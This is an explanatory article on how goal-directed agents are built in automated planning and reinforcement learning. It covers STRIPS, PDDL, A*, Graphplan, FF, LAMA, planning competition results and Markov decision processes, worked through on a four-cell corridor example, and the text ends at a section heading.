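# How goal-directed agents have been built in planning and reinforcement learning

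## What is a goal-directed agent?

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses its actions based on the outcomes it predicts for them. Examples include a route planner that picks the shortest road and a chess program that picks the move most likely to win. Most such agents come from two research traditions, automated planning and reinforcement learning. Automated planning searches for actions that reach a written goal. In reinforcement learning, the agent is trained over many trials to collect more of a numerical reward. Both traditions have roots in the 1950s and contribute to the software agents that people now build around language models.

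### Agent, environment and state

The *agent* is the part that chooses actions, and the *environment* is everything that responds to them. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action, then the environment changes and produces the next observation. The engineer decides where to draw the line between them. For a robot, the wheels usually count as part of the environment, because the program cannot choose whether a wheel slips.

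A *state* describes the situation in enough detail to predict what each action will do. A single observation may not include all of that detail. For example, a camera image of a closed door does not show whether the door is locked, so it is not enough to predict whether a push will open the door. A state would have to include whether the door is locked.

A robot stands in cell 1 of a corridor with four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, and a parcel lies on the floor of cell 2. The robot can move left, move right, pick up and put down, and it must carry the parcel to cell 4. A state consists of the robot's cell and the parcel's location, which is either one of the four cells or the robot's gripper, so there are 4 × 5 = 20 states. The state can omit the colour of the walls because it doesn't affect the result of any action.

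A *world model* predicts the next state from the current state and action. For the corridor, it is a table of 20 × 4 = 80 entries. For example, one entry specifies that if the robot is in cell 2, the parcel is on the floor of cell 2, and the action is to pick up, then the parcel will be in the gripper. A programmer can write the table, or the agent can learn it from experience. Older papers use the phrase differently. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) described a planner that searches a space of "world models", by which they meant what are now called states.

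### One task, stated twice

A *goal* is a condition on states, or on sequences of states, that the agent is to bring about. In the corridor, the goal is for the parcel to be on the floor of cell 4. Four of the 20 states satisfy this condition, one for each cell the robot could be in. A *plan* is a sequence of actions. The shortest plan that achieves this goal is to move right, pick up the parcel, move right twice, and put the parcel down.

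The goal condition does not account for time or risk. A robot that paces up and down forty times before delivering the parcel satisfies the condition just as well as one that delivers it directly. Suppose the robot can also run, covering two cells in one step, but drops and breaks the parcel one time in ten when it does. The condition "the parcel lies in cell 4" does not specify how much time the robot would have to save to justify that risk.

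The same task can also take the form of a *reward*, a number that the agent receives after each step. Let the designer pay 1 for the step that sets the parcel down in cell 4, end the task there, and pay 0 for every other step. (Researchers call a reward that is zero almost everywhere *sparse*.) The agent's objective is then the *return*, the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones counting for less:

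G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the five-step plan earns 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A robot that paces for ten steps before following the same plan earns about 0.23.

When outcomes are uncertain, the agent maximises its expected return, the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. This determines whether the robot walks or runs. If it starts in cell 2 with the parcel in its gripper, walking takes two moves and a put-down, for a return of γ². Running takes one move and a put-down and succeeds nine times in ten, for an expected return of 0.9γ. At γ = 0.95, walking has the higher expected return, 0.903 compared with 0.855. At γ = 0.8, running does, 0.72 compared with 0.64, and at γ = 0.9 the two are equal. Whoever chooses γ therefore also decides how carefully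 the robot handles parcels, perhaps without noticing.

The reward does not specify the goal. The agent receives a 1, with no description of the parcel or the cell. In this four-cell corridor, "set the parcel down in the last cell" and "set the parcel down in the fourth cell" produce the same reward at every step, so no amount of experience here can distinguish them. In a six-cell corridor, they would reward different placements. A written goal condition would at least show which of the two the designer had specified. Whether every goal a designer might have can be expressed by some reward is a harder question.

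A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. Suppose a wheel slips on the first move and the robot stays in cell 1. If it is following the five-step plan, it closes the gripper on nothing, rolls on to cell 3 and puts nothing down. A robot following the policy "with an empty gripper, go to the parcel" would instead move right again. A *value function* gives the expected return from a state, or from an action in a state, under a given policy. For the starting state and the shortest route, that value is the 0.66 above.

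### The General Problem Solver and Shakey

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver in 1957, according to UMBC ebiquity's *Allen Newell*. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) is an early account of it. The program's central method was *means-ends analysis*. It compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that removed differences of that kind. If the action was not yet possible, making it possible became a subgoal, and the program applied the same method to that subgoal.

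In the corridor, the difference is that the parcel is in cell 2 and should be in cell 4. Putting it down in cell 4 would remove the difference, but only if the robot is there with the parcel in its gripper. To pick up the parcel, the robot must first be in cell 2, which it can reach immediately by moving one cell to the right. The procedure is called "general" because it works on any problem for which somebody has written down the actions and the differences they remove.

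The Stanford Research Institute applied this idea in a mobile robot, Shakey, which ran from 1966 to 1972. Nilsson (1984) writes in *Shakey The Robot* that it could do tasks that required planning, route-finding and rearranging simple objects. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) describe the robot in *Shakey*, a retrospective co-written by two of its builders, as a rack of electronics with a television camera and a rangefinder on top. It had no arm, and it operated in half a dozen rooms containing large painted blocks.

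Shakey's software had several layers. The lower ones included routines for tasks such as going through a door, each written as a short table of conditions and actions. The program read down the table to the first condition that held, carried out the action beside it, and went back to the top. For example, if the robot was near a door and didn't know whether it was open, it took a picture of the door. If the door was open but the robot was not squarely in front of it, the robot lined itself up. In present terms, each table was a small policy. Because the program checked the conditions again after every action, it could retry an action that had not worked.

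Kuipers and colleagues point out that with these routines alone, Shakey could have reached only goals that a single preprogrammed action achieves. A planner called STRIPS, which used means-ends analysis from the General Problem Solver, combined the routines into plans. Because Shakey had to carry out its plans in real rooms rather than just print them, it also needed a program above STRIPS to monitor their execution. When a step failed, this program replanned from that point and reused what it could of the old plan. When the robot happened to be closer to its goal than expected, the program skipped ahead in the plan.

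### Dynamic programming and Samuel's checkers player

Reinforcement learning has a different ancestry. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman developed *dynamic programming*, a method for decisions that spread over many steps. It rests on one observation about the value of a state when the agent acts as well as possible from there on:

V(s) = the largest, over all actions, of [ r + γV(s′) ]

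where r is the immediate reward and s′ the state that follows. (This is the version without chance.) The value of a state thus depends only on its neighbours, and the calculation can run backwards from the end. With γ = 0.9, standing in cell 4 with the parcel in the gripper is worth 1, because putting it down earns the reward at once. One cell back is worth 0.9, and two cells back 0.81. Standing over the parcel in cell 2 is worth 0.73, and the starting state 0.66. Once all 20 states have a value, the best action in each is the one that attains the maximum, and the result is a complete policy.

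Searching twenty states is easy, but checkers has far too many to search completely. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, estimated that exploring every path would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. His program looked at least three moves ahead, and as many as twenty when captures were pending. It scored the position at the end of each line of play and chose its move on the assumption that the opponent would always make the reply worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board, such as mobility. In the main learning experiments, the program chose 16 features from a list of 38 that Samuel had supplied, and set their weights.

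The program learned the weights by comparing scores from successive moves. It stored the score of each position it reached, then looked ahead again a move later and compared the new score with the stored one. If the new score was higher, the program increased the weights of features that had counted in the earlier position's favour and reduced the weights of those that had counted against it. In present terms, the score was an approximate value function, and the program used later estimates to correct earlier ones.

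Samuel noted a flaw in this scheme. A score that just counted the squares on the board would be perfectly consistent from move to move but useless. The score had to be tied to winning, so Samuel calculated the advantage in pieces separately and did not let the program alter it. If the sign of that term were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would make it better at giving its pieces away. He therefore counted the term among the instructions that define the machine's task.

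Samuel also found that he needed discounting. With two kings against one, nearly every line of play still leads to a win, so a program that evaluates only whether it is winning can keep moving forever without finishing the game. He reduced the score slightly for each level of look-ahead, so that the program would choose faster wins and, when losing, slower defeats. Several of his earlier attempts at learning had failed because they lacked this "sense of direction".

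After 8 or 10 hours of machine time, Arthur Samuel's checkers program could play better than Samuel himself. That was a respectable amateur level, well below the program's later reputation. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program had a celebrated win in 1962 over Robert Nealey, who was billed as a master but didn't have the tournament results to match. In a rematch, it lost one game and drew five. In 1966 it lost all eight games against the two contenders for the world championship.

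Samuel's notes cite the chess program of Newell, Shaw and Simon but not Bellman's work, although he and Bellman were working on closely related recursions. Researchers only later combined dynamic programming with trial-and-error learning.

### What the word "goal-directed" claims

"Goal-directed" describes how a system selects actions and does not imply that the system is conscious or wants anything. Samuel treated learning the same way. He wanted a computer to behave in a way that people would call learning in a human or an animal, and he left the philosophy to others. Edward Feigenbaum was less guarded. In the Shakey retrospective, he recalls a large humanoid robot that a Japanese company showed him in 1993. It walked without falling and could climb stairs, but he writes that it "had no Mind". He found that it lacked symbolic processing, problem solving and goal-directed behaviour, all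 of which an engineer can look for in the software.

A machine that replays a recording of the corridor robot's five movements behaves identically to the robot if the parcel is where it was during the recording. If the parcel is moved to cell 3, the robot's planner takes the new state as input and returns a different sequence, but the replaying machine still closes its gripper in cell 2 and misses the parcel. The planner's movements depend on the goal and on a prediction of what each movement would do, while the machine repeats the same movements regardless of either.

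A thermostat is harder to classify. It responds to what it measures, and its set temperature looks much like a goal, but its only rule is "below 19 degrees, switch on". The engineer who wrote the rule predicted that switching on would warm the room. Nothing in the thermostat represents that effect, so if it were connected to a cooling unit by mistake, it would cool a cold room indefinitely.

The boundary between goal-directed agents and other systems is blurry, and reinforcement learning agents are a borderline case. A trained policy may be just a table of states and actions, and to act, the agent looks up an entry, much as a thermostat responds to the temperature. The argument for calling the agent goal-directed is that training set those entries based on the returns that followed when the agent tried different actions.

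### Where the two traditions part

In planning, people usually supply the world model. Shakey's programmers wrote down what each action required and changed, and a mistake in those descriptions produces plans that look sound but fail. A reinforcement learner can begin with no model. It is *model-based* if it then learns one and uses it to choose actions or to train, and *model-free* if it learns values or a policy directly from experience. Starting without a model means the learner needs many trials. A robot that picks among the corridor's four basic actions at random has one chance in 1,024 of finding the shortest plan in its first five steps, and it receives no reward until it delivers a parcel.

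A planner's objective is a goal condition, while reinforcement learning uses a reward, and this difference affects what happens when the objective changes. A planner told to bring the parcel back to cell 1 can use the same world model for the new goal. A policy trained to deliver to cell 4 will keep delivering there until someone retrains it, unless the designer made the goal one of its inputs. However, a reward can express trade-offs between quantities, such as time and breakage, that a bare goal condition cannot.

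Planners and reinforcement learners also do their computation at different times. A planner does most of it after receiving a goal, while the robot waits. A reinforcement learner does most of it during training and can then act almost immediately, even in states where a planner would have to start a new search. None of these distinctions is strict. Bellman's method needs a model from its user, as a planner does, but computes an answer for every state in advance. Samuel's program was given the rules of checkers and spent hours learning its weights, but it still searched for about thirty seconds before each move.

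## How does a planner find actions that reach a goal?

An automated planner takes a description of the initial state, the goal and the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. The description usually still follows the notation of STRIPS, the planner that ran on the robot Shakey, but the search methods have changed much more.

### Facts, actions and PDDL

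A *STRIPS task* consists of a set of facts, an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and the goal is a set of facts that must all be true at the end. Nine facts are enough to describe the robot and the parcel in the four-cell corridor: four for the cell the robot is in, four for the cell where the parcel lies on the floor, and one for the parcel being in the gripper.

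Each action has three lists of facts. The *preconditions* must be true before the agent can take the action. The *add list* contains the facts that the action makes true, and the *delete list* contains the facts that it makes false. Picking up the parcel in cell 2 looks like this:

- Preconditions: the robot is in cell 2; the parcel is on the floor of cell 2
- Add list: the parcel is in the gripper
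- Delete list: the parcel is on the floor of cell 2

The planner predicts the next state by adding the facts on the add list to the current state and then removing those on the delete list. All other facts stay the same, so the robot is still in cell 2. Fourteen such actions (three moves in each direction, four pick-ups and four put-downs) replace the 80-entry world model.

In 1998 Drew McDermott and colleagues introduced the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which one template describes the same action for every cell:

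```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?c)
  :precondition (and (robot-in ?c) (parcel-on-floor ?c))
  :effect (and (parcel-in-gripper) (not (parcel-on-floor ?c))))
```

The template is part of a *domain* file, which defines the kinds of facts and actions. A separate *problem* file lists the objects (here, the four cells), the initial state, and the goal. A *domain-independent* planner accepts any such pair of files and needs no other information about the task.

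### The Sussman anomaly

The General Problem Solver worked on one difference at a time, and the original STRIPS program also worked on one subgoal at a time. This approach can fail on a problem with only three blocks. Block C is on block A, and blocks A and B are on the table. In each move, the agent can take a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top of it, and put it on the table or on another clear block. The two subgoals are to have A on B and B on C.

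Suppose the planner begins with "A on B". It moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it cannot move B onto C without taking A off again. If it begins with "B on C", it needs only one move, but A is then at the bottom of a stack of three and the planner must take the stack apart to free it. A planner that never undoes a finished subgoal cannot reach the goal in either case. One that does undo them takes five moves if it began with "A on B" and seven if it began with "B on C". The shortest plan takes three moves by switching between the subgoals. It starts on "A on B" by moving C to the table, achieves "B on C" by putting B onto C, and then returns to the first subgoal and puts A onto B.

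Planning researchers call this the *Sussman anomaly*, after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. A planner can avoid it by searching through whole states, but the number of states grows quickly with the number of blocks, from 13 arrangements for three blocks to about 59 million for ten.

### A* search

A planner that cannot visit every state needs some indication of which ones are worth exploring. A *heuristic* provides this by estimating the distance from a state to the goal. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael developed the best-known method for using one, *A\** (pronounced "A star"), during the Shakey project and published it in 1968. A* keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet explored. From this list it always takes the state with the lowest value of

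f = g + h

where g is the number of steps taken to reach the state and h is the heuristic's estimate of the steps still to go.

In the corridor, a good heuristic counts the moves to the parcel, one pick-up, the moves from there to cell 4, and one put-down. In the initial state, g is 0 and h is 5, so f is 5. Each step of the shortest plan raises g by 1 and lowers h by 1, so f stays at 5. If the robot rolls past the parcel to cell 3, g is 2 and h is 5, so f is 7, and A* finds the goal without exploring that state. In blind search, where h = 0 everywhere, A* would first explore every state within four steps of the start.

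A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates the distance. With an admissible heuristic, the first plan A* returns is a shortest one. Suppose A* were about to return a seven-step plan when a five-step plan exists. Some state on the five-step plan would still be waiting on the list. Its f would be at most 5, because g counts the steps of that plan so far and h does not overestimate the rest. A* would therefore have explored that state before accepting the longer plan.

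The corridor heuristic works well because a person wrote it for the corridor. A domain-independent planner has to derive its heuristic from the PDDL files, and researchers didn't find good ways to do this until the 1990s.

### Graphplan and SATPlan

*The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) attributes the sharp rise in the speed of planners around the end of that decade to planning graphs, translation into logic, and heuristic search.

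Graphplan, which Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst published in 1995, builds a *planning graph* of alternating layers of facts and actions. The initial state forms the first layer. The next layer contains every action whose preconditions appear there, and the one after that contains every fact that could be true one step later, including old facts that persist. In the corridor, either "robot in cell 1" or "robot in cell 2" could be true after one step, but not both, because the move that adds one deletes the other. Graphplan marks such pairs as mutually exclusive.

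Graphplan adds layers until all the goal facts appear and no two of them exclude each other. It then works backwards, choosing for each goal fact an action that adds it. The preconditions of the chosen actions become the goals for the layer before. If every choice would combine two actions that exclude each other, Graphplan adds another layer and tries again. In the corridor, "parcel on the floor of cell 4" first appears after five steps, the length of the shortest plan. Without the exclusion marks it would appear after four, as if the robot could drive on to cell 3 while picking up the parcel in cell 2.

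In SATPlan, Henry Kautz and Bart Selman instead fixed the length of the plan and translated the question of whether such a plan exists into *propositional satisfiability*, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Every fact gets one variable for each moment, and every action gets one for each step. For a five-step plan in the corridor, that makes 9 × 6 + 14 × 5 = 124 variables. The formula requires the initial facts to be true at the start and the goal facts to be true at the end. It also requires that an action's preconditions hold when the agent takes it, that its effects follow, and that no fact changes unless some action changes it. A general-purpose solver then looks for values that make the formula true, and the actions whose variables are true form the plan. If no such values exist, the planner allows one more step and tries again.

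Using satisfiability solvers for planning was attractive because planners would benefit from every improvement in the solvers. According to Hoffmann and Nebel, Kautz and Selman predicted in 1999 that these solvers would improve so quickly that research on planning methods would become unnecessary.

### Ignoring delete lists

Heuristic search proved the strongest of these approaches because it has a simple way to compute an estimate from any STRIPS task. The planner treats all delete lists as empty. Once a fact becomes true in this *relaxed* task, it stays true, so the robot can be in cell 1 and cell 2 at once. The length of a plan for the relaxed task is the estimate for the real one. McDermott had this idea in 1996, and Blai Bonet, Gábor Loerincs and Héctor Geffner arrived at it independently in 1997 for the planner HSP.

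HSP does not construct the relaxed plan. It gives each fact f a weight that approximates the cost of making it true:

- weight(f) = 0 if f is already true
- otherwise, weight(f) = 1 + the smallest total weight of the preconditions of any action that adds f

The estimate for a state is the sum of the weights of the goal facts, on the assumption that the agent has to achieve each fact separately. Hoffmann and Nebel give a small example in which that assumption fails. There are two goals, G₁ and G₂, and nothing is true at the start. One action adds G₁ and another adds G₂, and both have the precondition P. A third action adds P and has no preconditions. P is like a single key that opens two locked doors.

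P has weight 1, since one action achieves it. Each goal has weight 1 + 1 = 2, so HSP's estimate is 4. The task takes only 3 steps, because the agent needs to fetch the key only once, while HSP counts P twice.

Hoffmann and Nebel's planner, FF (Fast-Forward), corrects this by running Graphplan on the relaxed task. Because no action deletes anything, no two actions or facts exclude each other, and the backward search never has to revise a choice. In the example, the search selects the two actions that add G₁ and G₂. Both require P, so P becomes a single goal in the previous layer, and one more action achieves it. The relaxed plan has 3 actions, which is the correct distance.

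HSP's heuristic is not admissible, since it estimates 4 for a distance of 3. FF's isn't either, because its relaxed plan need not be the shortest one. Neither planner therefore guarantees a shortest plan. An alternative is to count only the layers of the relaxed graph, which gives 2 here and never overestimates. However, Hoffmann (2011) notes in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* that estimates of this kind have generally given poor guidance in practice.

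FF combines its estimate with a greedy search called *enforced hill-climbing*. From the current state, it looks at all states one step away, then two steps away, and so on, until it finds one with a lower estimate. It moves to that state and repeats the search from there. FF also uses the relaxed plan to choose which actions to try first. If it can't find a state with a lower estimate, it starts over with a slower search that can go back to earlier states.

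A search guided by the relaxed estimate solves the Sussman anomaly in three moves without considering the order of the subgoals. The shortest relaxed plan from the initial state has three moves, so the estimate starts at 3. Of the three possible first moves, only putting C on the table lowers it to 2. After that, putting B on C lowers it to 1, while putting A on B leaves it at 2, because A would have to come off again before B could move.

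Ignoring deletions also leaves out some steps that a real plan needs. Suppose the corridor robot must deliver the parcel and finish in cell 1, where it started. The real plan takes eight steps, but the relaxed plan takes five, because "robot in cell 1" stays true even after the robot leaves.

### Landmarks and LAMA

A *landmark* is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan. In the corridor, "parcel in the gripper" is a landmark because the robot has no other way to move the parcel. "Robot in cell 2", "robot in cell 3" and "robot in cell 4" are also landmarks. A planner can test a fact by removing every action that adds it and checking whether the relaxed task still has a plan. If it doesn't, the fact is a landmark, because a task that has no plan when deletions are ignored has none when they are included.

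Another estimate is the number of landmarks the agent still has to reach, which is five at the start of the corridor task, counting the goal itself. LAMA, a planner by Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal that first competed in 2008, uses this count alongside FF's heuristic. It keeps a separate list of waiting states for each estimate and takes states from both, so if one estimate is misleading in some part of the search, the other can still guide it. If a goal fact becomes false again, LAMA counts it as a landmark to reach again, so once the robot has left cell 1, the count includes its return there. After finding a plan, LAMA spends any remaining time searching for a better one.

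LAMA is still competitive. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that it came fourth of 22 in one track of the 2023 planning competition and outperformed every entrant in another.

### Why hard problems have easy instances

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. "Complete" means that every other problem in the class can be translated efficiently into this one. Nobody has found an algorithm that solves PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time, and most researchers believe that none exists, though nobody has proved this.

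Planning is hard partly because a short problem description can require a very long plan. For example, a few dozen STRIPS actions can describe a binary counter with 30 digits, and counting from all zeros to all ones takes more than a billion steps.

Ignoring delete lists makes it easy to find a plan because facts only accumulate. The planner can keep applying actions until the goal appears or nothing new becomes true, and it never needs the same action twice. Hoffmann and Nebel prove that their method of extracting a relaxed plan takes polynomial time. But Bylander also proved that finding a shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard. If each action adds several of the goal facts, the planner has to find the smallest set of actions that covers all of them, which is a standard NP-hard problem. FF therefore uses a relaxed plan that may be longer than necessary.

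These results describe the worst case over all tasks expressible in STRIPS, and the usual test domains are much easier. In Blocksworld, the agent can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block, although finding the *shortest* plan is harder. Hoffmann and Nebel observe that almost all test domains of their time had a similar shortcut to a non-optimal plan. A domain-independent planner is not given these shortcuts, though, so its success still needs an explanation.

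Hoffmann looked for one in 30 domains, including all those from the first four planning competitions. He treated the search space as a landscape in which the height of each state is the length of its shortest relaxed plan, which he calls h⁺. Goal states lie at height zero, and a search that always goes downhill can fail in three ways. It can enter a *dead end*, from which no plan reaches the goal although a relaxed plan still exists. For example, a lorry with fuel for only one more trip can drive forever in the relaxed problem, where driving never uses up the fuel. The search can also get caught in a *local minimum*, where every way out leads uphill, or wander across a *bench*, a flat region where differences in height can't guide it.

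Hoffmann proved that 24 of the 30 domains have no such hidden dead ends. In 17 of these 24, the number of steps needed to escape any local minimum stays below a fixed limit, however large the task, and 13 of the 17 have no local minima at all. In 12 of the 17, the number of steps needed to escape a bench also stays below a fixed limit. Logistics, in which lorries and aircraft deliver packages, is one of the easiest domains.

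For those 12 domains, enforced hill-climbing with h⁺ takes polynomial time. The time needed to search d steps ahead grows exponentially with d, but if d never exceeds a fixed limit, each escape takes time polynomial in the size of the task. Each escape lowers h⁺ by at least one, so the number of escapes is at most the h⁺ value of the initial state.

FF cannot use this guarantee directly, because computing h⁺ is NP-hard. However, its approximate heuristic identifies exactly the same dead ends, and Hoffmann found by measurement that in many domains the rest of the landscape is also similar to that of h⁺. He writes that he and Nebel were surprised to find so many domains suited to a search method they had already invented. The match is less surprising because they had chosen FF's methods by watching them run on eight standard domains, including Blocksworld and Logistics.

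### The International Planning Competition

The International Planning Competition has compared planners on shared PDDL tasks since 1998. Four of its domains appear often in the literature. In Blocksworld, the agent rearranges stacks of blocks. In Logistics, lorries carry packages within cities and aircraft carry them between cities. In Rovers, used in the 2002 and 2006 competitions, vehicles on another planet collect samples, take pictures and send the data to a lander. In Sokoban, used in 2008 and 2011, a warehouse worker pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so a single bad push can make the goal unreachable.

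HSP was competitive with the four other planners at the 1998 planning competition. At the next competition, in 2000, FF outperformed every other fully automatic planner, and heuristic search handled far larger tasks than Graphplan-based systems could. By Hoffmann's count, 12 of the 13 planners in 2004 that did not aim for optimal plans used relaxed plans in their heuristics.

The results for 2002 depend heavily on the measure used. Among the fully automatic planners, *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (2011) lists 372 solved problems for LPG, 331 for MIPS and 237 for FF, but FF attempted far fewer problems than MIPS and solved 83 per cent of them, compared with 65 per cent for MIPS. All three solved far fewer problems than SHOP2, which solved 899 of 904. *SHOP2* (2011) explains that the planner competed as "hand-tailored", meaning that people had written instructions for each domain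 on how to break its tasks into smaller ones. Another hand-tailored planner, TLPlan, solved 894. Good advice about a domain evidently helped more than any general search method of the time.

Later competitions had separate tracks for different planning aims. In the *optimal* track, only shortest or lowest-cost plans count. The *satisficing* track accepts any plan but scores better ones higher, and the *agile* track rewards speed. Under the International Planning Competition's *Evaluation schema* for 2008, planners in the optimal track had 30 minutes per problem and lost all their points in a domain if they produced a single non-optimal plan there.

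Optimal planning is still difficult. *LeanPlan* (2026) tests A* with heuristics that a language model writes for each domain, along with proofs that they are admissible. This method solves 53 of 595 tasks from the 2023 competition that are larger than any of the training examples. The strongest domain-independent heuristic in the comparison solves 13, and blind search solves none.

### Have planners improved, or only been tuned?

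The simplest score is *coverage*, the number of tasks a planner solves within fixed time and memory limits. Lequen and colleagues used it to compare 29 planners from 25 years of competitions. They repaired the old programs, ran them on modern computers, and gave each one 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory per task. They used 30 tasks from each of 42 domains, choosing versions large enough to challenge current planners.

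| Planner | Competition | Main method | Tasks solved (of 1,260) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 1998 | Heuristic search, additive weights | 37 |
| BlackBox2 | 1998 | Planning graph and satisfiability | 42 |
| FF | 2000 | Heuristic search, relaxed plans | 537 |
| Fast Downward | 2004 | Heuristic search, causal graph | 379 |
| LAMA | 2008 | Landmarks and FF's heuristic | 644 |
| LAMA | 2011 | Same, with a revised search | 781 |
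| Madagascar-pC | 2014 | Satisfiability | 380 |
| Saarplan | 2018 | Portfolio of planners | 926 |
| Levitron | 2023 | Combination of two planners | 953 |

On modern hardware, FF solves more than 14 times as many tasks as HSP, and no planner in the comparison beats its total until LAMA, eight years later. Since then, the best total has risen with every competition. Some of that rise comes from combining planners, as in Saarplan and Levitron, rather than from new ways of searching. Kautz and Selman's prediction has not come true on these tasks, since Madagascar-pC, built 14 years after FF, solves fewer of them.

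Critics of the competition often say that its entrants fit its domains too closely. Hoffmann and Nebel acknowledged a bias of this sort in FF, since they had developed and tested it on the same well-known examples. Lequen and colleagues found a much more blatant case in the source code of SGPlan's 2008 entry, which relied on knowledge of particular domains, and they excluded the whole SGPlan family from their comparison.

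FF could not have been tuned to domains introduced after it was built, so its results on them test how well its methods work on new problems. On the domains introduced in 2008, it solves 119 tasks, one more than the version of LAMA that competed that year. On the domains introduced in 2014, it solves only 15, compared with 67 for the 2011 version of LAMA, which also predates them. FF's methods therefore carry over to new domains, but less reliably than LAMA's. Newer planners are not better in every domain. System R, from 2000, solves all 30 tasks in the Scanalyzer domain, where almost no other planner solves more than 20.

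A planner can also solve many tasks overall but do poorly in one domain. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) reports results on 90 tasks per domain. LAMA solved 61 in Blocksworld, 70 in Rovers and 41 in Sokoban. The main versions of the paper's own learned method solved every task in Blocksworld and Rovers, but only 40 to 42 in Sokoban.

### The 2026 numeric tracks

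Plain STRIPS has no convenient way to describe quantities such as fuel or money. *Numeric planning* adds numeric variables, which actions can raise or lower and preconditions can compare with a threshold. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) extends the relaxation to these variables. If a task only requires quantities to be large enough, the relaxation ignores every decrease, just as it ignores delete lists, so the lorry's tank never empties. FF used this method in the numeric domains of the 2002 planning competition.

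The International Planning Competition gave numeric planning its own tracks in 2023. The organisers reported in *IPC-23 Numeric Track* that few teams had taken part, but they had assembled the first public collection of numeric domains. Percassi (2025), in *International Planning Competition for Numeric Track*, announced a second edition for 2026, again limited to fairly simple, linear conditions and effects.

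The 2026 International Planning Competition kept its domains and problems secret until the evaluation to stop teams from fine-tuning their planners to them. Each team had to submit its source code and could enter at most two configurations per track, which had to differ in substance and not just in their settings. Under these rules, designers can still build planners that favour the kinds of problem used in earlier competitions.

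The planning conference ICAPS scheduled the announcement of the results for 1 July 2026. Oxford Robotics Institute's *GOALS@ICAPS Recap* confirms that the organisers, one of whom works at the institute, presented the results at the conference, but it gives no winners or scores. Heidelberg University's *Count Downward* describes a family of planners that entered the optimal, satisficing and agile tracks, but it doesn't give their placings. The planners' heuristics solve a simplified version of the numeric task that treats groups of states as single states, and use the distances in that version to guide the search.

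## How does an agent act when outcomes are uncertain?

A STRIPS action has exactly one result, but in the real world wheels slip and tyres go flat, so a plan that looks sound can fail at any step. An agent can prepare by working out in advance what to do in every state it might reach. Or it can assume that its actions will work, and make a new plan when one of them doesn't. Preparing for every state leads to better decisions, but it often takes too much computation.

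### Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a decision problem with chance outcomes in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It has five parts:

- a set of states
- a set of actions
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a, s′), the reward for that step
- γ, the discount factor

"Markov" refers to the assumption that earlier history makes no difference to the probabilities.

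Bellman's equation for the value of a state now has to average over the possible next states:

V(s) = the largest, over all actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

Here Σ is a sum over all states s′.

Suppose the corridor robot has no parcel and only has to reach cell 4. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. Arriving pays 1 and ends the task, and γ is 0.9. For cell 3, next to the goal, the equation becomes

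V(3) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(3)

V(3) appears on both sides because the robot may still be in cell 3 after trying to move. Solving for V(3) gives 0.8 / 0.82, or about 0.976. Cell 2, two cells from the goal, has a value of about 0.857, and cell 1 about 0.752. If the wheels never slipped, the values of cells 3, 2 and 1 would be 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The difference is small because a slip in this corridor only delays the robot.

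### Value iteration and policy iteration

The corridor is easy to solve by hand because moving right is obviously best. In most MDPs, the best action in one state depends on the values of other states, which depend in turn on the best actions there. *Value iteration* starts with a guess, such as zero for every state, and repeatedly uses the right-hand side of Bellman's equation to compute new values from the old ones. In the corridor, the values spread backwards from the goal:

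| Sweep | Cell 3 | Cell 2 | Cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.944 | 0.576 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.783 | 0.415 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.839 | 0.639 |
| 8 | 0.976 | 0.857 | 0.752 |

Value iteration converges because each sweep shrinks the largest error. Suppose no state's value is wrong by more than d. The sweep averages the values of the possible next states for each action, and this average can't be wrong by more than d either. Multiplying it by γ reduces the error to at most γd. If every action's score is within γd of its correct value, the highest score is within γd of the correct highest score. After k sweeps the error is at most γᵏd. At γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps are enough to reduce any initial error to less than 1 per cent of its size. At γ = 0.99 the same guarantee takes 459 sweeps, so an agent that gives more weight to the distant future may need more computation.

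*Policy iteration* works on the policy directly. It computes the value of every state under the current policy by solving a set of linear equations. Then, in each state, it switches to any action that would score higher given those values, and repeats. If the corridor robot's first policy is "always move left", every state has value 0. Moving right from cell 3 would earn 0.8 on average, so the first round changes the action there. The second round changes cell 2, the third changes cell 1, and the fourth changes nothing. The method always stops because the number of policies is finite (eight here, with two actions in each of three cells) and none can come up twice, since each change raises the value of some state and lowers none.

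Both methods need the probabilities P. An agent without them has to learn values from experience, as the next section describes.

### Hidden states and the tiger problem

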